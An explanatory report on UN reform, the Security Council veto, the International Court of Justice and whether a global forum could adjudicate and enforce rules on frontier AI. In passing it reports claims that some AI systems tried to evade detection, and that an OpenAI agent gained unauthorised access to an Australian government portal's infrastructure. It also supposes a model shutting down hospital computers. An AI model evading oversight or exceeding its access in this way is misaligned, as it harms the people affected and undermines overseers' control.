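# United Nations reform and whether a global forum can judge technology disputes and enforce rules on frontier AI

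## The United Nations, its organs and what a technology dispute is

The United Nations (UN) is an international organisation of 193 member states, nearly every state in the world. Its founders created it in 1945 with a treaty, the UN Charter, which still sets what each part of the organisation may do. Its purposes are to keep international peace, help states settle disputes peacefully and promote cooperation on economic, social and humanitarian problems. The United Nations' *UN Structure* describes it as "neither a supra-State nor a government of governments". It has no army, levies no taxes and depends on its members for money and political will.

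In September 2026 the heads of two leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, spoke at the UN Security Council and asked governments to set safeguards on the technology their companies build, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. Whether the UN or any other international body could do so depends first on legal powers, which differ greatly among UN organs.

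### The organs and their powers

The main legal difference is between binding decisions, which states must carry out, and recommendations, which they may legally ignore. The UN mostly produces recommendations.

The General Assembly seats all the UN's members, with one vote each. Under the United Nations Charter, it may discuss anything within the Charter's scope, and decisions on important questions such as peace and security need a two-thirds majority. Its resolutions are generally recommendations, which members need not follow. The main exceptions concern the UN's internal affairs. The Assembly approves the budget and sets each member's share, and a member that falls two full years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature, but the treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

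The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Security Council has the widest reach of any UN organ. It can impose binding obligations on all 193 UN members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* (2026). To do so, it usually first determines, under Article 39 of the Charter, that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then decide on measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications (Article 41), or on military action if those measures would not be enough (Article 42). Members agree in Article 25 to carry out its decisions, and under Article 103 that duty overrides their obligations under any other treaty, including trade agreements.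 The Charter's protection of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state" does not block these enforcement measures.

When the Security Council is only helping parties settle a dispute, it recommends procedures or terms and does not impose them. Its decisions on anything other than procedure need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them.

The International Court of Justice, in The Hague, decides legal disputes between states. It can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, meaning its legal power to decide. Its judgments are final and binding, but only on the parties and only in that case. The Court also gives advisory opinions on legal questions from UN organs and agencies, but these do not bind states.

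The Secretariat is the UN's staff, led by a Secretary-General whom the Assembly appoints on the Council's recommendation. The Secretary-General can bring any matter that may threaten peace before the Council but cannot command a government. António Guterres, who has pressed for rules on AI for much of his ten-year tenure, is stepping down, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of his successor critical to the UN's work on AI. The Economic and Social Council, another principal organ, has 54 members and studies, recommends and coordinates. The Trusteeship Council, also a principal organ, suspended its work in 1994 after the last territory under its supervision had gained self-government or independence (United Nations, *Main Bodies*).

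The specialised agencies do much of the technical work. UNGM's *The UN System Organizations*, a page on the UN's procurement portal, lists fifteen of them, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization. Each has its own governing bodies, secretariat and budget, and some are older than the UN; the ITU began as a telegraph union in 1865. Whether an agency can bind anyone depends on its founding treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cooperates with the UN and reports to the General Assembly but is not a specialised agency. The World Trade Organization (WTO) also cooperates with the UN but is not part of the UN system.

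### Four jobs

A global forum on technology has four jobs: making rules, finding facts, judging disputes and enforcing decisions. Suppose states wanted to cap the computing power a company may use to train one AI model. They would have to agree on the cap and on who must respect it. Somebody would have to find out how much computing power a given data centre had used. If a state claimed that an overrun fell under a national security exception, somebody would have to decide whether it was right. If the state was wrong and carried on, somebody would have to make it stop, or at least penalise it for continuing.

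The UN's main organs divide the jobs unevenly.

| Body | Making rules | Finding facts | Judging disputes | Enforcing decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Recommends; adopts treaty texts that states may join | Starts studies | Recommends ways to settle | Has no general power over states |
| Security Council | Can impose duties on all members to protect peace | May investigate any dispute that could endanger peace | Recommends terms of settlement | Sanctions and armed force |
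| International Court of Justice | None; applies existing law | May ask any person or body to carry out an enquiry | Binding judgments between consenting states | None of its own |
| Secretariat | None; may propose | Reports and studies | None; may mediate | None |
| Specialised agencies | Technical rules and standards, under their own treaties | Collect data in their fields | Some have procedures of their own | Usually weak |

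A body can do one of these jobs well and have no part in another. If a state ignores a judgment of the Court, the other party may turn to the Security Council, which acts under a different procedure, subject to the veto, and only "if it deems necessary". The IAEA's inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but the agency has no sanctions to match the Council's. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, only supplies governments with evidence. The WTO does more of the jobs than most bodies. Its members negotiate the rules, its panels judge complaints, and as a last resort it can authorise the complaining government to retaliate.

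Whether the UN could regulate AI is therefore several questions, which may have different answers. For example, a forum might produce a reasonable set of rules but have no way to know whether anyone follows them.

### Frontier AI and the argument over shared rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) uses the term in much the same sense. Newer models soon overtake older ones, so a rule that names today's models soon covers the wrong ones. A rule can instead refer to compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, which developers often count as a total number of arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^21 in a hundred days, and ten thousand such chips together perform about 8.6 × 10^25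 in the same time. A treaty can limit this total, but it is a rough measure of danger because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

Governments that want shared rules worry partly about misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, and partly about loss of control, where a system acts against its instructions and people cannot reliably stop it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, raised both with the Security Council in September 2026, along with the concentration of power in few hands. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio said that some leading companies' systems had already tried to evade detection, and that no country could contain the risks alone. Much of the case for a global forum depends on that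 last claim. If a model trained in one country can do damage in another, the second country's laws apply too late or do not reach far enough.

France, which called the meeting, also argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation. This matters because the Council's strongest powers depend on its finding a threat to the peace. Smaller states have a different interest. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask the United States and China for a safety pause and wants institutions that can set safeguards and standards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions first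 and leaves detailed duties to later agreements.

The United States is the most open opponent of global AI governance. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had made the economic argument in June, saying that governments should see AI as a source of growth and opportunity before they think of restricting it, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). China has a different objection. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation but warned the Council against "digital hegemony" and technology blocs that force countries to take sides, according to ABC News.

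Countries disagree partly on the principle of sovereignty and partly because they hold different positions in AI development. The country that is ahead loses the most from a common limit. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by accepting it, and is exposed to the same accidents.

### Four kinds of technology dispute

States quarrelled over technology long before frontier AI, and their technology disputes fall into four kinds.

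Some technology disputes concern the use of a shared resource, such as radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts, phone calls and satellite links. If one state's satellite transmits on a frequency that a neighbour's television service already uses, the neighbour's viewers lose their picture, and neither government can permanently fix the problem alone. States coordinate their use of spectrum through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

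Other technology disputes concern trade and export limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China, and China filed a complaint at the WTO that December. These disputes are about whether a government may withhold a technology or keep a foreign one out, and governments often argue that national security requires such restrictions.

A third kind of technology dispute concerns intellectual property, where one government complains that another fails to protect its companies' inventions or creative works from copying. The United States has used WTO procedures in this way on behalf of its film and music companies, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Such cases are a regular but small part of the WTO's work. According to a WTO brochure, 34 complaints between 1995 and 2014 cited the organisation's agreement on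 intellectual property, while 387 cited its general agreement on trade in goods.

The last kind is harm that a system built in one country does in another. In mid-2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to the infrastructure behind an Australian government portal for health statistics (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

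These kinds of dispute can overlap, as when a state limits chip exports because it fears what a rival's AI might do. But they differ in the rules and procedures available to a state that wants to complain. Spectrum has an agency with detailed rules, and trade and intellectual property have agreements that include a procedure for disputes. No specialised court exists for cross-border harm by an AI system, and no specialised treaty on AI safety covers the main developers' home states. The injured state must rely on general international law, chiefly the duty of due diligence, under which a state must take reasonable steps to stop activity under its control from harming others. Most fears about frontier AI concern this kind of harm, for which the rules and procedures are least developed.

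### Why companies stand outside

Under Article 34 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, only states "may be parties in cases before the Court." Likewise, only WTO members can bring or answer a complaint there, and membership is open only to governments and separate customs territories. This is because states make treaties, so treaty duties normally fall on states, and each state governs the companies on its territory through its own law. A company with a grievance must persuade a government to take up its case, and the government may refuse or trade the claim for something it wants more.

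Some international tribunals do hear claims from companies. Investment treaties, for example, often allow a foreign investor to sue the state in which it invested. This mostly helps companies bring claims against states, but a country harmed by a foreign AI system needs a way to bring a claim against the company behind it.

A state harmed by an AI model would have to bring its claim before the International Court of Justice against the state where the developer is based. It would have to show both that the model did the damage and that the host government broke a duty of its own, for instance by failing to take reasonable precautions. The developer would probably hold the best evidence, such as training records and logs of what the system did. The Court may call on the states before it to produce documents, but if a state refuses, the consequence stated in the Court's Statute is that the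 Court formally notes the refusal.

National courts are another option. Australia's inquiry into the portal breach will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to ABC News. A government can apply its own criminal law to a foreign company, but getting evidence or payment from abroad is harder and may require help from the company's home state.

This matters more because very few firms build frontier models. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that those firms and their home governments have the power to slow development. Guterres argued in November 2026 that the companies themselves must be held accountable, and compared them with the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But when the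 Security Council names a company in a sanctions list, it relies on states to freeze the money. The state with the most direct control over OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States, which opposes global rules on AI and holds a veto in the Council.

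## How the veto stops the Security Council from settling disputes

A permanent member of the Security Council can use its negative vote, or veto, to defeat a mild recommendation as well as sanctions or military action. It can therefore stop the Council from helping to settle a dispute, even one to which it is a party.

### From complaint to vote

Any UN member may bring a dispute to the Council. The Council's president, who changes each month, opens each meeting with a provisional agenda. If a member objects, the Council holds a procedural vote, which needs nine of the fifteen members to pass and cannot be vetoed. In March 2026 Russia objected at the start of a meeting on sanctions against Iran, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). Russia and China voted against the agenda and lost 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Particle.news' *UN Security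 Council Clears Debate on Iran Sanctions Panel After Procedural Vote*.

A permanent member can therefore rarely keep a subject out of the Council. Its one way to do so is the "double veto", in which it vetoes the proposition that a question is procedural and then vetoes the question itself. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) lists some vetoes of this kind.

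Once a matter is on the agenda, one or more members draft a resolution. Recommendations on settling a dispute fall under Chapter VI of the Charter, and binding measures against threats to the peace under Chapter VII. Drafts under Chapter VII usually cite it, but citing Chapter VI is not customary. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that diplomats sometimes leave the legal basis vague so that more members can support the text.

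For both kinds of resolution, the nine yes votes must include the "concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council has long treated a permanent member that abstains as concurring, although the phrase seems to require all five to vote yes. The International Court of Justice accepted the Council's interpretation in 1971. A permanent member can therefore show that it dislikes a resolution without blocking it. On 11 March 2026, Russia and China abstained on a resolution condemning Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours, and it passed by 13 to 0, as Lederer and Amiri reported in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026).

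For an elected member, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because a draft needs nine yes votes to pass. If a draft falls short of nine, a permanent member's no does not count as a veto. On 30 October 2026, one draft on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975, failed because of a veto and another failed for lack of votes. Russia vetoed a US draft that backed Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the UN peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then received three yes votes, one no and eleven abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto. The mission's mandate ran out the next day, according to Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026).

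Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, though not under Chapter VII. Security Council Report lists eight cases in which members complied between 1946 and 1951, and cites the legal scholar Enrico Milano's count of 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Members have complied extremely rarely since 1960, when Argentina stayed out of a vote on the transfer of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory to Israel. Russia vetoed draft resolutions on its own annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2014 no Council member invoked the rule when explaining its vote, and the other permanent members may have feared losing their own right to vote in later disputes. Lawyers also disagree about who is a "party" and whether a "dispute" differs from a "situation", so a member that doesn't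 want to abstain can argue that the rule doesn't apply.

### How much a veto is worth

The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power in 1954. It treats the fifteen members as supporting a resolution one at a time, in random order. The member whose support first makes the group able to pass the resolution is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, and the fifteen indices add up to 1.

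An elected member is pivotal only if exactly eight members come before it: all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. If a permanent member is still missing, the resolution cannot yet pass. If four elected members have already joined the five permanent ones, it has passed already. There are 84 ways to choose three members out of nine. The eight in front can stand in 8! orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1) and the six behind in 6! orders, out of 15! orders in all:

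84 × 8! × 6! / 15! = 4/2145 ≈ 0.0019

When the veto applies, the ten elected members together have about 1.86% of the voting power. The five permanent members split the remaining 98.14% equally, about 19.6% each, so each has roughly 105 times the voting power of an elected member. In a procedural vote, where nobody has a veto, each of the fifteen members has 1/15, or about 6.7%.

The index treats every order as equally likely, although states have allies and enemies. It gives France and the United Kingdom the same score as Russia, although neither has cast a veto since 1989. It also doesn't account for abstention, which lets a resolution pass without a permanent member's support, so the index understates the importance of the elected members' votes. Seven elected members can block any draft by withholding their votes. The index measures power over the Council's vote, but not over what happens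 if a state ignores the resolution.

### The record of vetoes

The permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, blocking 265 proposals, according to SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union's vetoes count as Russia's, and China's include one that the Taiwan-based government cast in 1955, when it held China's seat.

| Permanent member | On new UN members | On peace and security | Total | Since 1990 |
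|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Two later votes bring Russia to at least 158 vetoes and China to at least 23. Other counts are higher. The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, lists 162 for Russia and 95 for the United States as of August 2026. Some of the difference may come from how compilers treat votes on amendments and single paragraphs.

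In the Security Council's first two decades, the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did, because the UN's membership leaned towards the West. Decolonisation changed that balance, and the United States cast its first veto in 1970. It has since used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, at ten. Vetoes then became more frequent. Security Council Report counts 47 in the ten years from 2015 to 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them together with China.

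The United States vetoed a draft resolution for a ceasefire in Gaza on 4 June 2025, although the other 14 members supported it (Global Issues, *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza*, 2025). It vetoed another that September, at the Council's 10,000th meeting. According to UN News' *Security Council* (2025), that draft also demanded the release of all hostages held by Hamas and an end to Israel's limits on aid.

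The war in Iran began on 28 February 2026 with US and Israeli attacks. In March, a Russian draft resolution on the fighting got only four votes in favour and would have failed even without the US vote, which Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) called a veto. On 7 April, Russia and China vetoed a draft from Bahrain on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil. The draft had 11 votes in favour. The Russian and Chinese ambassadors objected that it blamed Iran alone and ignored the causes of the war, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council vetoes resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In September, both countries vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, again despite 11 votes in favour (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

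These counts leave out vetoes that members only threaten. Bahrain's first draft would have let states use "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for military force. After Russia, China and France objected, the sponsors reduced this to defensive means, and later removed the Council's authorisation. Lederer and Amiri reported that the version Russia and China vetoed only "strongly encourages" states to coordinate the defence of shipping. In other cases the sponsors give up before a vote, and often no public document shows it.

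The permanent members can also block business without a formal vote. By August 2026, the Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who should lead its sanctions committees, because all five permanent members must consent to the appointments, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

### The deadlock over the next Secretary-General

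António Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, and the Council must first recommend a successor, with at least nine votes and no veto. To find out which candidates could pass, the Council holds informal secret ballots called straw polls. Each member marks every candidate as "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". The Council does not publish the results, but they leak.

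Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the first poll on 30 July with ten votes in favour. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, had nine. Rodrigues-Birkett led the second poll on 21 August by eight to seven, and Grynspan regained the lead in the third on 18 September by nine to eight. Negative votes for both rose in the third poll, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

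By mid-November the Council had held eight straw polls for Secretary-General without a result. The ninth, on 20 November, used coloured ballots to distinguish permanent members' votes, as Goldberg explained in *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General* (2026). A "discourage" vote from a permanent member signals that it may veto the candidate. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, called on candidates without enough support to step aside, according to Massoud's *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (2026).

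The tenth poll, on 30 November, produced these results for the four leading candidates, as ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members who discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
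| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had more than the nine votes she needed, but two permanent members opposed her. Nusseibeh, a diplomat who entered the race late, had cut the number of permanent members opposing her from three to one in ten days but was still one vote short. Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, was further from nine votes and had more permanent members against him.

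The Council still had no candidate on 4 December. Waltz said all 15 members wanted a decision before the end of the year but that the Council might have to make "contingency plans". The Charter has no provision for a failure to agree, according to Massoud's *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (2026). Some diplomats think an under-secretary-general could run the organisation as a caretaker while the Council looks for new candidates. There is a precedent of sorts from 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, and the General Assembly extended his term by three years on its own authority.

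The veto also affects disputes that never reach the Council, because the five governments that hold it decide who becomes Secretary-General, and they are the most likely to resent a Secretary-General's mediation or warnings.

### The case for the veto

The founders had practical reasons for the veto. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had let any member of its council block action, and the United States had never joined it. Giving a veto only to the major powers made deadlock less likely and gave those powers a reason to take part. The major powers would also supply most of the troops for any military action, so they wanted a say before it began. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of states. The US senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they could also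 report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them.

The record mostly supports the founders' view that the veto would keep the great powers in the UN. All five permanent members still belong after more than eighty years. Japan left the League of Nations in 1933 after the League's assembly adopted a report against the Japanese occupation of Manchuria. Japan voted against the report, but its vote did not count. If the Security Council had been able to condemn Russia over Ukraine, or the United States over Iran, one of them might have left in the same way. It is hard to prove that the veto kept them in, because UN membership has other benefits that could also have made them stay.

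The veto is also meant to keep the UN from going to war with a great power. The Council has never authorised force against a permanent member. It came closest to such a war in 1950, when the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings and could not veto help for South Korea. By the end of the year, forces under the UN flag were fighting troops from the People's Republic of China, which did not yet hold the Chinese seat and so had no veto either.

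The founders' fear of war justifies only a small part of what permanent members block. They have vetoed ceasefire demands, a panel of experts and 60 applications for membership, none of which would have started a war. Some governments argued in 1945 that the veto should not apply to the peaceful settlement of disputes, and the fear of war gives little reason why it should. The veto also has not kept the permanent members themselves from going to war, as the wars in Ukraine and Iran show.

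Russia defends the veto differently, arguing that it forces members to compromise. It sometimes does, as in July 2022, when Russia vetoed a draft on cross-border aid to Syria and the Council then agreed on terms for continuing the aid. The Hormuz draft is evidence against this view, since its sponsors gave up most of its content and two members still vetoed it.

### What the rule means for a dispute over AI

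The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and both hold vetoes. Suppose a model from a company in one of them shut down hospital computers in a third country. The injured state could probably get the matter discussed if nine Council members agreed, since the veto does not apply to agenda votes. It might then ask the Council to recommend an inquiry and compensation under Chapter VI. The developer's home state should abstain if it is a party to the dispute, but it could deny being one by arguing that a private company caused the damage, and then veto the draft. If the draft ordered sanctions under Chapter VII, the home state could veto it even as a party to the dispute, because the duty to abstain does not apply to Chapter VII decisions.

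A dispute between the United States and China would be even harder to settle, because each could veto any finding against itself. The Council has already failed in a similar way over weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution by Japan and the United States on preventing an arms race in outer space, which had 13 votes in favor. A rival Russian draft failed the next month with seven votes for and seven against, according to SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025).

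The Council could still act on AI where the five permanent members' interests coincide. For example, if they and four elected members agreed that every state must keep dangerous models away from terrorists, they could bind all other UN members without their consent. Such an agreement may be difficult, since ABC News lists AI among the issues that divide the permanent members. Binding limits on American and Chinese developers would need both governments to vote in favor or abstain, so supporters of those limits would still have to persuade them.

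## How a case reaches the International Court of Justice and what follows a judgment

Fifteen judges decide cases at the International Court of Justice by majority, and no state has a veto. A permanent member of the Security Council can still avoid a ruling by refusing to let the Court hear the case. If it loses, it can veto any attempt by the Council to enforce the judgment.

### Three routes to jurisdiction

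Two states can sign a special agreement to send one dispute to the Court. They mostly do this over land and sea borders, where both want an answer and either government can accept a loss in court more easily than it can concede in negotiations.

A state can also rely on a treaty clause that lets one party take another to the Court over what the treaty means or whether someone broke it. Hundreds of treaties have such clauses, which alone account for more than a third of the cases between states since 1946. The Court may then decide only disputes about that treaty. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, no clause between them covered the use of force, so Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention over Russia's claim that Ukraine was committing genocide. In 2024 the Court ruled that it had no power to decide whether the invasion itself broke the convention.

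The widest route is a standing declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, known as the optional clause. A state that makes one accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance for legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. Iceland filed a declaration in February 2026, bringing the total to 75, according to *International Law in Brief*, a bulletin of the American Society of International Law. That is fewer than two in five UN members.

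The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction. France ended its own in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the United States did so in 1986. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has ever made one. The Republic of China made one in 1946, but the People's Republic refused to recognise it after taking over China's seat.

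Many declarations contain large exceptions. Britain's excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries, such as Australia, and disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members also consent. States can also change their declarations in response to a lawsuit. Iran filed a declaration on 26 June 2023, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, the Verdragenbank, and sued Canada the next day over the seizure of Iranian state property. Two months later Canada narrowed its own declaration and began to require six months' written notice before another state sues it. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, considers the changes a withdrawal in effect, because a government with six months' warning has time to withdraw its consent altogether.

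A state facing a claim can also rely on an exception in the other state's declaration. Norway did this in 1957 to block a French claim, although its own declaration had no such exception.

### From application to judgment

A state that fears irreparable damage before the Court decides its case may ask for provisional measures, which are interim orders. The Court grants them if it appears to have jurisdiction, the rights claimed are plausible and the danger is urgent. It ruled in 2001 that these orders are binding.

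The case starts with written arguments. The respondent often objects that the Court lacks jurisdiction, which suspends the rest of the case and can add a year or two. If the case proceeds, the two sides exchange further pleadings and argue at public hearings, and the judges then usually deliberate for about half a year. A contested case commonly takes around four years, but the length varies widely.

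| Proceeding | Request | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine v. Russia, provisional measures | February 2022 | March 2022 | 18 days |
| South Africa v. Israel, provisional measures | December 2023 | January 2024 | 4 weeks |
| Nicaragua v. United States, judgment | April 1984 | June 1986 | 2 years 2 months |
| Congo v. Uganda, judgment | June 1999 | December 2005 | 6 years 6 months |
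| Congo v. Uganda, compensation | June 1999 | February 2022 | 22 years 7 months |
| Advisory opinion on aid to Palestinians | December 2024 | October 2025 | 10 months |
| Advisory opinion on climate change | March 2023 | July 2025 | 2 years 4 months |

The Court can give an advisory opinion without a respondent or any state's consent. The General Assembly and the Security Council can ask it any legal question, but specialised agencies can ask only about matters within their own work. In 1996 the Court refused a World Health Organization request about the legality of nuclear weapons because that was not a health question, then answered a General Assembly request on the same subject that day.

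### After the judgment

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the loser does not comply, the winner may go to the Security Council, which can recommend or order measures. The Council has never ordered measures on this basis. Article 27(3) requires parties to a dispute to abstain from certain Council votes, but it does not mention decisions under Article 94. A permanent member that loses a case can therefore veto measures to enforce the judgment against it.

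The winning state's other options are mostly slow. In 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for damage to two warships that had struck mines in the Corfu Channel and for the deaths of 44 sailors. Albania refused to pay, so Britain held on to Albanian gold that the Allies had recovered after the Second World War. The two governments settled only in 1992.

### Nicaragua v. United States

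In 1979 the left-wing Sandinista movement overthrew Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza. The Reagan administration accused the new government of arming rebels in El Salvador, and from 1981 it funded, trained and armed Nicaraguan rebels known as the contras. In early 1984 agents working for the Central Intelligence Agency mined Nicaraguan harbours, and the mines damaged merchant ships from several countries. On 4 April the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the mining.

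The United States expected Nicaragua to sue, so on 6 April 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz sent the UN a letter excluding all disputes with Central American states from the Court's jurisdiction, with immediate effect. The 1946 declaration in which the United States had accepted that jurisdiction required six months' notice before termination. Nicaragua sued three days after the letter. In May the Court ordered the United States to stop mining Nicaragua's ports, and even the American judge voted for that part of the order.

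The judges were more divided over jurisdiction. Nicaragua had signed a declaration in 1929 accepting the jurisdiction of the Court's predecessor but had apparently never completed the ratification. In November 1984 the judges held by 11 votes to 5 that the declaration still counted and that the United States was bound by the notice period in its own declaration. By 14 to 2 they also found jurisdiction under the two countries' 1956 friendship treaty. The United States said in January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case. That October it gave notice that it was ending its declaration, effective April 1986. The withdrawal did not affect the pending case, because the Court judges consent as of the day a case begins.

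On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled for Nicaragua on most points, with votes of 12 to 3 on the main ones. It held that the United States had broken the law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and attacking its ports and oil installations, which were uses of force, and by supporting the contras, which was intervention. It rejected the defence that the United States was protecting El Salvador. An American reservation prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, so they relied on customary law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The three dissenters, from the United States, Britain and Japan, thought the Court had exceeded its jurisdiction or misjudged the facts. Because no American lawyers appeared, the judges had to test Nicaragua's evidence themselves.

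Nicaragua lost one argument that matters for artificial intelligence, which was that the United States was responsible for the contras' own killings and kidnappings. The judges agreed that American money, weapons and training had been essential to the contras, but held that the United States would be responsible only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

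The ruling didn't stop the war. Two days before it, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the contras, and the aid went ahead. Nicaragua went to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed one draft resolution in July and another on 28 October. The October draft, which called for "full and immediate compliance" with the judgment, had 11 votes in favour, with Britain, France and Thailand abstaining. The General Assembly adopted a similar text within days by 94 votes to 3, but it was not binding. Nicaragua then asked the Court to fix compensation, but the Sandinistas lost the 1990 election. The new government, which wanted American aid, dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid compensation.

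The American withdrawal is still in force forty years later. A state with a grievance against the United States now needs a treaty clause that lets it sue, and there are fewer of those than before. In 2005 the United States left the protocol that had let Mexico sue it over the treatment of foreign prisoners, and in 2018 it announced that it was ending a friendship treaty that Iran had also used to sue it.

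### How often states comply

The Nicaragua case is the best-known example of defiance, but it is not typical. In February 1994 the Court awarded Chad a strip of desert that Chad and Libya had fought over for two decades, and Libya withdrew its troops by the end of May. Nigeria also complied, though it took nearly six years to finish handing over the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon.

Nobody keeps an official record of compliance, so estimates come from scholars who trace what happened after each case. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), found compliance with about two-thirds of the Court's judgments from its first decades to the early 2000s. Colter Paulson's *Compliance with Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice since 1987* (2004) covers a shorter period and allows for degrees of compliance. Paulson found problems with five of fourteen judgments,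 mainly delay or partial compliance. Aloysius Llamzon (2007) also studied the years after the Nicaragua case, but asked whether the losing state had substantially done what the Court required, and concluded that it nearly always had.

Much of the difference comes from how compliance is defined. The rate is 64% if only Paulson's nine smooth cases count, and it approaches 100% if late and partial compliance also count. The period studied matters too, because studies that begin in 1987 leave out both Albania's refusal to pay and the Nicaragua judgment. Some judgments require no action from the losing state, so scholars have to decide whether doing nothing counts as compliance.

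States comply less often with provisional measures than with final judgments. Matei Alexianu (2023) found that they had complied with roughly half of the measures. This is not surprising, because the Court tends to order them during wars. Russia, for example, ignored the March 2022 order to suspend its military operations in Ukraine.

These compliance rates don't predict how a powerful state would react to a ruling on something it cares about. Governments that expect to defy the Court usually avoid its jurisdiction, so their cases aren't counted. Ginsburg and McAdams found that compliance was highest when both sides had agreed to litigate.

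### The Australian breach

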